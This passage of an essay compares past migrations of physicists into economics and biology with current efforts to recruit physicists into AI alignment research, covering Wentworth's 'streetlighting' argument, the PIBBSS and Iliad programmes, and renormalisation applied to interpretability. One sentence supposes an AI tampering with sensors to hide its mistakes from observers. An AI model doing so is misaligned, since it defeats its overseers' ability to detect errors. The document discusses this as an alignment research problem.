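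Price impact fits this explanation worst, because the theory of Gabaix and the Boston physicists appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where authorship was among the most concentrated in the discipline. Graduates of Harvard and MIT made up 37% of the journal's authors from 2003 to 2012, and Gabaix had a Harvard doctorate and a post at MIT. His case suggests that outsiders could get published with an insider's help.

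### Weak or familiar work

Critics in the host fields usually had a simpler explanation, that the migrants' work was wrong or not new. Some sympathetic observers partly agree. *Duality of knowledge, singularity of method* says econophysicists often exaggerate their contribution by claiming to bring new concepts into economics.

The research on wealth and crashes shows most clearly why some of the work was accepted and some was not. Angle had published the exchange model long before, the model could not be tested with tax data, and the crash formula did poorly on past crashes. The one part that finance adopted, the noise limit for correlations, was new and easy to check.

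Network science is the hardest case for this explanation. Simon and Price had anticipated preferential attachment, and the claim that scale-free networks are everywhere did badly in tests. Yet other fields cite and use the physicists' network research more than almost anything else in the table. People in those fields could use an algorithm for finding communities without believing in universal laws. The idealised neurons of McCulloch and Pitts and the square-root formula for price impact were also tools that engineers, biologists or traders adopted and could use while ignoring the larger theory.

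Roehner explains the weak results without blaming either side. When young physicists gathered in Göttingen around 1925 to create quantum mechanics, experimenters had spent decades turning their measurements into precise laws, such as those for the light that atoms emit. Stanley's group in Boston attracted students and visitors in the same way in the late 1990s, but economics had plenty of data and few precise relationships between variables. Roehner concludes that it was too early for a comprehensive theory. Research on price impact supports him, since theories improved once researchers had a well-measured law to explain. But fat tails were also well measured by the late 1990s, and no theory of them has won general agreement.

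### Different questions

Some migrants may have worked on questions that did not interest the host field. Jovanovic and Schinckus (2016), in *Breaking down the barriers between econophysics and financial economics*, attribute the misunderstanding between economists and econophysicists partly to different scientific cultures. Economists expect explanations to start from people's choices, so they often see econophysics as description without theory.

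Jovanovic and Schinckus think this view is mistaken, but they say econophysicists still need a vocabulary shared with economists, models that explain how power laws arise, and statistical tests to identify them. Some of this existed by 2016, including Gabaix's model and the tests of Clauset and colleagues, so supplying it was not enough by itself to win acceptance. Their 2013 article *Econophysics* also faults physicists for being reluctant to adopt the hypotheses of financial economics.

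Econophysicists often say that economists reason from principles and physicists from data. Ausloos, Jovanovic and Schinckus (2016) call this contrast very confusing, and the cases support them. Officer's rejection of stable laws started from data, while the wealth-exchange models started from a principle, the conservation of money. Stauffer suspected that the deepest divide lay within disciplines, and that theoretical physicists might be closer to theoretical biologists than theoretical biologists were to experimental ones.

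Helbing and Balietti would object that a host field's questions are a poor standard, since the hard part of research is often to ask the right one. They give three reasons why trained people neglect important facts:

- They have never learned to see them.
- They see them but lack the tools to interpret them.
- They understand them but underestimate what follows from them.

This warning is fair, and it also applies to physicists, who were trained to look for universality. But it can't show that any particular neglected question deserved attention.

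The search for general laws of complexity fits the explanation best, partly because it can be compared with other work from the Santa Fe Institute. Few biologists had asked whether all adaptive systems evolve to the edge of chaos, and few took up the claim that they do. The institute's theory of metabolic rate answered an old question, and ecologists and physiologists took it up, though it may also have helped that some of its creators were ecologists. The work on fat-tailed returns fits the explanation worst, because economists had been asking about the tail exponent since 1963 and still thought the physicists had added little.

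### Rewards at home

Physicists could also ignore a host field because other physicists rewarded their work anyway. Roehner dates econophysics as an institution from when physics journals began to accept papers on economic and social problems. He praises Stanley, as an editor of *Physica A*, for not imposing his own taste. Stanley liked to connect models closely to data, but he also welcomed papers that were purely theoretical or purely empirical. This made the field lively, but it also meant that authors did not have to combine theory with data.

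Physicists had good reasons to value some of this work. Jovanovic and colleagues name three areas in which finance has influenced physics: the study of systems far from equilibrium, the separation of signals from noise, and the role of information in complex systems. But in 2003 Stauffer wrote that many people in physics departments still rejected such work.

The wealth-exchange models are the best example here too. Physicists could work on them for years without knowing of Angle's work because physics journals kept publishing the results. Rewards within their own field may therefore help to explain why some of the work was weak or repetitive, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

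The explanation based on rewards in the home field fits mathematical biophysics worst. Rashevsky had left physics, and a university paid him to do biology, so he had good reason to persuade biologists. He still became isolated, partly because he had founded his own journal. Rewards at home also explain why migrants kept going without acceptance better than they explain why host fields did not accept their work.

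### The trouble with difficult cases

The table includes all eight migrations because they had trouble, which limits what we can learn from the features they share. Suppose 50 migrations succeed and 50 fail, and 40 in each group begin by publishing in their own journals. Someone who studies only the failures would find separate journals in 80% of them and might blame the journals, although the successes had them just as often.

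Physicists in early molecular biology show that the worry is real. Max Delbrück was a theoretical physicist who, like Rashevsky, received Rockefeller money. In 1935 he published an influential paper on the gene with a geneticist and a radiation physicist, in an obscure Göttingen journal. He studied viruses that infect bacteria, the simplest organisms he could find, hoping they would reveal new laws of physics. They did not, but he helped to found molecular biology and shared a Nobel prize in 1969.

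Max Delbrück's best-known experiment, with the biologist Salvador Luria, appeared in the journal *Genetics* in 1943. They wanted to know whether viruses cause bacteria to become resistant or whether resistant mutants already exist. They grew many separate cultures and exposed each one to a virus. If the virus caused resistance, each bacterium would have the same small chance of surviving, and the variance in the number of survivors would roughly equal the average. If mutations came first, a culture with an early mutant would contain many of its resistant descendants, and the variance would be far larger than the average, which is what they found.

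Unlike Rashevsky, Delbrück learned to do experiments, worked with biologists and took up a question that bacteriologists were already arguing about. But one success can't show which of these differences mattered, or whether he simply picked a better problem.

Acceptance is also an imperfect guide to correctness. *Nature* published the 1/f pattern in the fossil record, which was an artefact, while the square-root law of price impact passed a severe test in Tokyo without displacing Kyle's linear model in economics. A low rating for recent work may just mean that it is recent, since Stauffer reported that a few biologists had begun to cite physicists' simulations of ageing only after a decade.

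### How to separate the explanations

A fairer comparison would choose its papers before anyone knew how they would fare. Researchers could collect every paper that physicists published on markets, social networks or living cells in 1998, say, and match each with one on the same subject by a member of the host field. Judges from both sides, who had not seen the later citations, would rate the papers for novelty, evidence and connection to questions in the host field's recent journals. The explanations predict different results:

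- If host fields were closed, physicists' papers would receive fewer citations there than equally good papers by insiders on the same questions.
- If the work was weak or familiar, the gap would disappear among papers with equal ratings for novelty and evidence.
- If the questions differed, the gap would be small for papers on established questions and large for the rest.
- If rewards at home were responsible, physicists who depended on the host field for a job would write papers that it accepted more readily than those of equally able physicists who kept their physics posts.

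The last prediction is the hardest to test, because people who choose to move may already think more like the host field. Changes in the job market would help. For example, if a shortage of physics posts pushed some graduates into economics departments, a researcher could compare them with graduates who finished a few years earlier and stayed in physics.

Journals could test for closure more directly. If authors and referees agreed, editors could send out the same manuscript with a physics department listed for some referees and an economics department for others. They could also have each paper written in two versions, one that starts from a regularity in the data and one that starts from people's choices. If the listed department changed referees' verdicts, that would point to prejudice against outsiders. An effect of the version would point to disagreement about what a good explanation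 is. Such a trial would measure only publication, so citations, use and academic jobs could still follow a different pattern.

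## Recruiting physicists and other outsiders into AI alignment

Some researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, are asking physicists for help, something economists and sociologists seldom did. Several programmes now pay physicists and mathematicians to join the field. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) makes the best-known case for recruiting them. It is an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish.

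### The case for recruiting physicists

John Wentworth starts his essay from the claim that most alignment research addresses problems that are easy to make progress on, rather than those that will decide whether a highly capable AI is safe. He calls this "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. He doesn't defend the claim in the essay, but links to earlier writing that does.

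He then explains how this could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose one newcomer, Alice, works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another subject. Another newcomer, Bob, works on debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and gets some small, concrete results. Funders can see Bob's results but can't measure whether they matter, so he stays. Suppose also that half of all newcomers start on hard problems and half on easy ones, and that 10% of the first group stay in the field, compared with 80% of the second. Eight out of nine of those who remain will then be working on easy problems.

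Some people also give up before funders can judge them. Carol, a third newcomer, notices the worst part of Alice's problem, which is that an AI might tamper with the sensors so that no observation could reveal a mistake. She can't see how to start on it, so she turns to a simpler version and justifies the switch afterwards.

Wentworth thinks people who see a way to start are less likely to give up, and in his experience these are most often physicists. In the comments on the essay, he said he valued physicists more for how much applied mathematics they know than for their intelligence. People usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles one they already know how to solve. He puts the required level at roughly "physics postdoc", though he has only an undergraduate degree himself and says the skills matter more than the certificate. He says the field has instead recruited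 mostly from university clubs for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that prioritizes existential risks, and that most club members are undergraduates.

Finally, he wants the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the present field. This follows from the story of Alice and Bob, since physicists who joined the existing field would face the same rewards that led Bob to stay and Alice to leave.

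The argument is coherent, but there is little evidence for it. Wentworth's main example is ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, where most participants saw ways to attack the hard problems. People who saw none would have had little reason to attend. He also isn't a neutral observer, since *Announcing ILIAD* lists him as leading a track at the first conference.

### Objections

The most direct objection came from someone who recruits and trains people for AI safety and thought the idea had already failed in practice. He had organised a symposium in France for medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from the École normale supérieure, the country's most selective science school. The people who later succeeded in the field were highly motivated, had read the alignment literature and were willing to publish their work online, but they were not the strongest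 students. He found little correlation between very high intelligence and the quality of people's later work, so his bootcamps now choose participants by several criteria.

This is useful testimony, but it doesn't quite test Wentworth's proposal. The recruits were students, who hadn't yet acquired the toolkit he had in mind, and a colleague replied that nobody had tried to recruit people with doctorates. We would also expect a weak correlation among selected people even if ability mattered a good deal. If ability and later output have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, the correlation falls to about 0.2 among the top 5% by ability, because their abilities differ so little. The finding still suggests that recruiters should look at other qualities once applicants are very able.

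He also pointed to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, who spent two years at OpenAI. The field-builder thought Aaronson's work there used techniques he already knew and didn't help safety much. Aaronson's main project, a way to mark AI-written text so that a computer could recognise it, did draw on cryptography. But his case is weak evidence either way, because he is only one person and isn't a physicist.

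Another commenter thought the scarce quality was the willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before special relativity, and advised against putting physics postdocs in a room and hoping for progress. Somebody replied that such examples suffer from survivorship bias, because nobody remembers the obsessive people who spent ten years on a mistake.

LessWrong users disagreed about the essay when they reviewed the posts of 2024. One reviewer scored it −4, arguing that what Wentworth calls streetlighting is often a sensible choice of tractable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical background of participants in MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers. Another scored it +4 and praised its account of recruitment and of why people avoid hard problems, but thought people could also do great work by following their curiosity. Delbrück's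 career supports that last point, since he went into biology looking for new laws of physics and found something else.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, shared some of Wentworth's concerns but disliked the use of the conference in what he called a culture war. He thought dismissing mainstream research would make it harder to win support for theory. He also passed on a comment by Adam Shai, a researcher who uses physics to study neural networks, that people who reject the mainstream approach have to show that theirs works better. Shai warned them not to become permanent outsiders who talk about interesting ideas but make no progress.

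### The programmes

The oldest programme for outsiders is the PIBBSS fellowship, run since 2022 by an organisation now called Principles of Intelligence. It invites researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour, including neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics and law, to spend about three months on an alignment project. *Retrospective*, by Nora and Dusan, describes the 2023 round, which had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Most fellows had a doctorate or were finishing one, and a handful had no mentor. The fellows worked remotely at first, then for six weeks in Prague. They wrote three reports on their goals, their plans and how the project might fail, then presented their results at a public symposium.

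Nora Ammann, one of the two organisers, also announced the first ILIAD conference, in 2024. Iliad, the organisation that grew out of it, concentrates on mathematics and physics.

| Programme | Intended for | Length | What participants do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS fellowship | Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from many fields | About three months | Research with a mentor |
| PIBBSS × Iliad residency (announced 2025) | Mathematicians, physicists and similar | Six weeks | Develop a research proposal |
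| Iliad Intensive (from April 2026) | People with strong mathematics | Three or four weeks | Take a taught course |
| Iliad Fellowship (from June 2026) | Mostly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers | 11 to 14 weeks | Research with a mentor |
| ILIAD conference (yearly since 2024) | Researchers on the theory of alignment | Five days | Propose and lead sessions |

The residency paid between $6,000 and $15,000 depending on seniority, according to *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*. In 2026 the organisers replaced it with the Intensive and the Fellowship. *What is the Iliad Intensive?* describes a full-time course of 20 one-day modules, with more mathematics and less coding than ARENA, an older course for alignment engineers. The organisers planned for 150 to 200 people at the August 2026 conference, according to their notice *Announcing*, compared with just over 100 in the first two years.

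Iliad's admissions policy is almost the opposite of the field-builder's advice. In *Announcing*, its notice of the autumn 2026 programmes, Iliad says it will choose applicants by "estimated mathematical strength". It is also expanding quickly, and *Announcing Iliad’s New 2026 Fellowships* adds cohorts starting in October, November and December because "timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon. Iliad could test the field-builder's claim on the people Wentworth wanted to recruit by keeping its admission scores and comparing them with its fellows' later work.

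Most of the evidence about results comes from the organisers and participants. Nora and Dusan report that some of the 2023 fellows joined alignment organisations, and that a law professor moved into the field and wrote a paper on how liability law could reduce catastrophic risks from AI. One fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into the study of artificial networks, a finding that may be as useful as a positive result. *Retrospective*, on the 2024 round, reports that six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher, though the mentors had helped to choose the projects. One mentor placed a fellow's paper at the 70th percentile of its subfield, which is good for a newcomer but far from the breakthrough Wentworth hopes for.

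*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS. About 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, by a preliminary count, and more than 10% of fellows had gone on to another fellowship. These figures don't show how good the alumni's research is, or whether they would have entered the field without a fellowship, since people who apply already want to work on AI safety. Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed would be a better test of the fellowships' effect.

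### Renormalisation and the inside of neural networks

Physicists have already brought a specific method to alignment. Renormalisation describes how a system's laws change when someone looks at it less closely. A row of arrows, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), is the simplest example. Give each pair of neighbours s and s′ a weight of e^(Kss′), so that a larger K makes neighbours more likely to agree. Then remove every second arrow by adding up the weights for its two possible positions. If the arrows on either side of it agree, the sum is e^(2K) + e^(−2K). If they disagree, it is 2. The remaining arrows therefore behave like a new row with strength K′, where

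e^(2K′) = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K)) / 2.

If K starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01 over four rounds, so arrows far apart hardly affect one another. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks in this way and relevant if it grows. Universality follows because two systems that differ only in irrelevant quantities look the same from far enough away.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to apply renormalisation to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Any readable account of a large network leaves out most of the detail. An auditor needs to know that the missing detail can't cause dangerous behaviour, and renormalisation might provide an upper limit on its effect.

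Greenspan and colleagues' main example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. A small one may find a single feature for "scientist", while a larger one splits it into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, much like looking at a material more closely. But the user chooses how finely the tool divides things, and the network may organise its knowledge at a different level of detail. The researchers want tools whose resolution matches the network's own.

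The main difficulty is that a network has no obvious equivalent of distance. In a row of arrows, it is easy to see which ones are neighbours. In a language model, the scale might be the length of the text, the depth of the layer or the strength of a pattern in the data, and Greenspan and colleagues think that researchers will have to discover the right one. They don't claim that networks strictly obey renormalisation. They also ask how far a network is from a critical point and whether universality classes constrain its behaviour, which are questions Shalizi accused econophysicists of skipping. The paper is a research plan, so nobody can yet say whether the method beats simpler ones.

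Lauren Greenspan, its first author, also thinks that theoretical physicists overvalue simplicity and tend to treat everything as a bell curve, which may work badly on messy web data. Physics might look more reliable than it is when applied to AI, because its intuitions developed alongside centuries of physical theory and experiment. She is enthusiastic about the approach but advises against judging good science by one discipline's standards so early in the field's development.

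Another idea from physics has passed an experimental test. James Crutchfield, who helped to refute Packard's edge-of-chaos result, also developed a theory of how best to predict a random process. Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024. They generated sequences from a process with three hidden states. Even an ideal observer of the sequence can only assign a probability to each state, and the theory predicts that these probabilities, plotted in a triangle, form a particular fractal. The group trained a network only to predict the next symbol and found the same fractal in its internal activity. The prediction could easily have failed, though the experiment used a tiny network and a made-up process. *Announcing ILIAD2* lists Crutchfield and Shai among the people expected at the 2025 conference.

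### How isolated alignment already is

Physicists who joined alignment would enter a field that is partly cut off from machine learning. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who publish first, and sometimes only, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. The forum admits people whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to get in. In 2023 David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, reported that people outside universities said they avoided machine-learning conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write conference papers, or were too busy.

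There is also a reasonable case for publishing quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. LessWrong's discussions can be quicker and more detailed than a referee's report. Econophysicists had similar reasons to like preprints and *Physica A*, but as a result their referees didn't know the economics.

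Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complain much as the economists did that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with their conferences and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Transformer gives no count of such cases, but tests against older methods suggest that the complaint deserves attention. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford found that writing an instruction in the prompt controlled a language model's behaviour better than sparse autoencoders did. Two months later Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple linear classifier detected harmful requests better than its sparse autoencoders did, and gave the autoencoders a lower priority. It is a good sign that insiders reached this conclusion about their own method, but they did so only after several years of enthusiasm.

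Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a different division, between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers worry mainly about controlling advanced systems, and ethics researchers about present harms such as discrimination. They searched 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for papers on either subject and kept 6,442, by 20,690 authors. They used keyword lists to label each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed, then looked at who had written papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp.

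Roytburg and Miller also give figures for each camp, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These are consistent with the headline figure of more than 80% only if the calculation leaves out collaborations with mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. The network covered only people with two or more papers. The study therefore shows that safety specialists seldom write with ethics specialists, but not that more than 80% of all collaborations stay within one camp. The division is still real, because about half of the collaborations among specialists would stay within a camp if they chose partners at random.

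Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a general pattern in science, where a few people have very many co-authors. The distances between authors are better evidence of separation, as 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

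Their data also suggest that alignment researchers publish outside their own forums, since 2,874 of the papers were purely about safety and all had appeared at established conferences. The study leaves out forum posts and preprints, so it can't show how much alignment work never reaches a conference.

### What recruiters could take from the earlier migrations

Neither Wentworth nor his critics discuss econophysics, so applying the earlier migrations to alignment is an inference. Those migrations are most relevant to Wentworth's wish for a separate community. Econophysicists had one, and it let them work for years on wealth-exchange models without learning about Angle's work. Alignment is already partly separate from machine learning, so a community of physicists separate from alignment would be even further from the people most likely to recognise an old idea.

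Wentworth's best precedent is the group that Max Delbrück built around the viruses that infect bacteria. From 1945 its members taught a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor that trained physicists as biologists within weeks. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, was among the students. Although the group was close-knit and had its own style, its members published in journals that other biologists read, and Delbrück had persuaded them to work on the same seven viruses so that laboratories could check each other's results. The Iliad Intensive resembles the summer course, but alignment theorists have not agreed on an equivalent of the seven viruses.

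The choice of venue can depend on the kind of claim. A forum suits half-formed ideas, which conferences would reject. A claim to have found a better way to read a network's internal activity should go to referees who know the existing methods, which for language models means a language-processing conference. The journal *Quantitative Finance* served this purpose for physicists and finance researchers. Roytburg and Miller recommend something similar for AI safety and ethics, with joint conference tracks and review panels drawn from both fields.

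Mentors matter for the same reason. PIBBSS pairs most newcomers with an alignment mentor, whereas Rashevsky's students and the early econophysicists mostly had no mentor in their host fields. But an alignment mentor may not know the relevant work in statistics or language processing. The physicists learned about Angle from Lux, who read both literatures. A fellow working on interpretability could therefore use a second adviser from language processing, even for a single meeting at the start. The organisers already struggle to find enough mentors, so one meeting may be all they can arrange.

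Programmes could also require a comparison with the best existing method. PIBBSS fellows already write a report at the start of their projects, which could name the simple method that the new one has to beat. Physicists' most successful recent contribution to AI shows why this helps. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in its size, its training data and the computing used. Developers soon used their formula to plan models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the measurements with a better training procedure and got a different formula. Given ten times the computing power, Kaplan's formula called for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times the data, while Hoffmann's called for about 3.2 times as much of each. Another team corrected the mistake within two years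 because it had the means and every reason to run the test.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Physicists who move into alignment can get paid and find mentors, and they can publish without the usual credentials. The closed hiring and slow journals that kept physicists out of economics barely exist in alignment, so newcomers have less need to form a separate community. Wentworth favors separation for a different reason, which is that he worries the field will welcome physicists and redirect them to easier problems, rather than reject them.

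Alignment is also a young field. When physicists arrived in finance, economists had studied the tails of returns for thirty years, but nobody has a comparable body of established results on how to align an AI more capable than its designers. Newcomers are therefore more likely to repeat old work on tools, where statistics and language processing have long histories, than on the central questions. Experiments are easier too, because a researcher can copy a neural network, change one part and run it again, which nobody can do with a stock market.

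Stauffer thought that acceptance between distant fields takes decades, but Iliad is adding cohorts because it expects very powerful AI soon. If Iliad is right, a separate community won't have time to develop on its own and persuade the rest of the field later.

The greatest difference is in how success can be recognised. A trading firm that uses the wrong formula for price impact loses money, and Kaplan's formula could be checked against the next model. Alignment researchers can run similar tests on present systems, but those who work on far more capable ones have nothing to test yet. The lack of tests is why Wentworth distrusts visible progress, and it also makes it hard to tell whether the physicists he wants to recruit are making progress.
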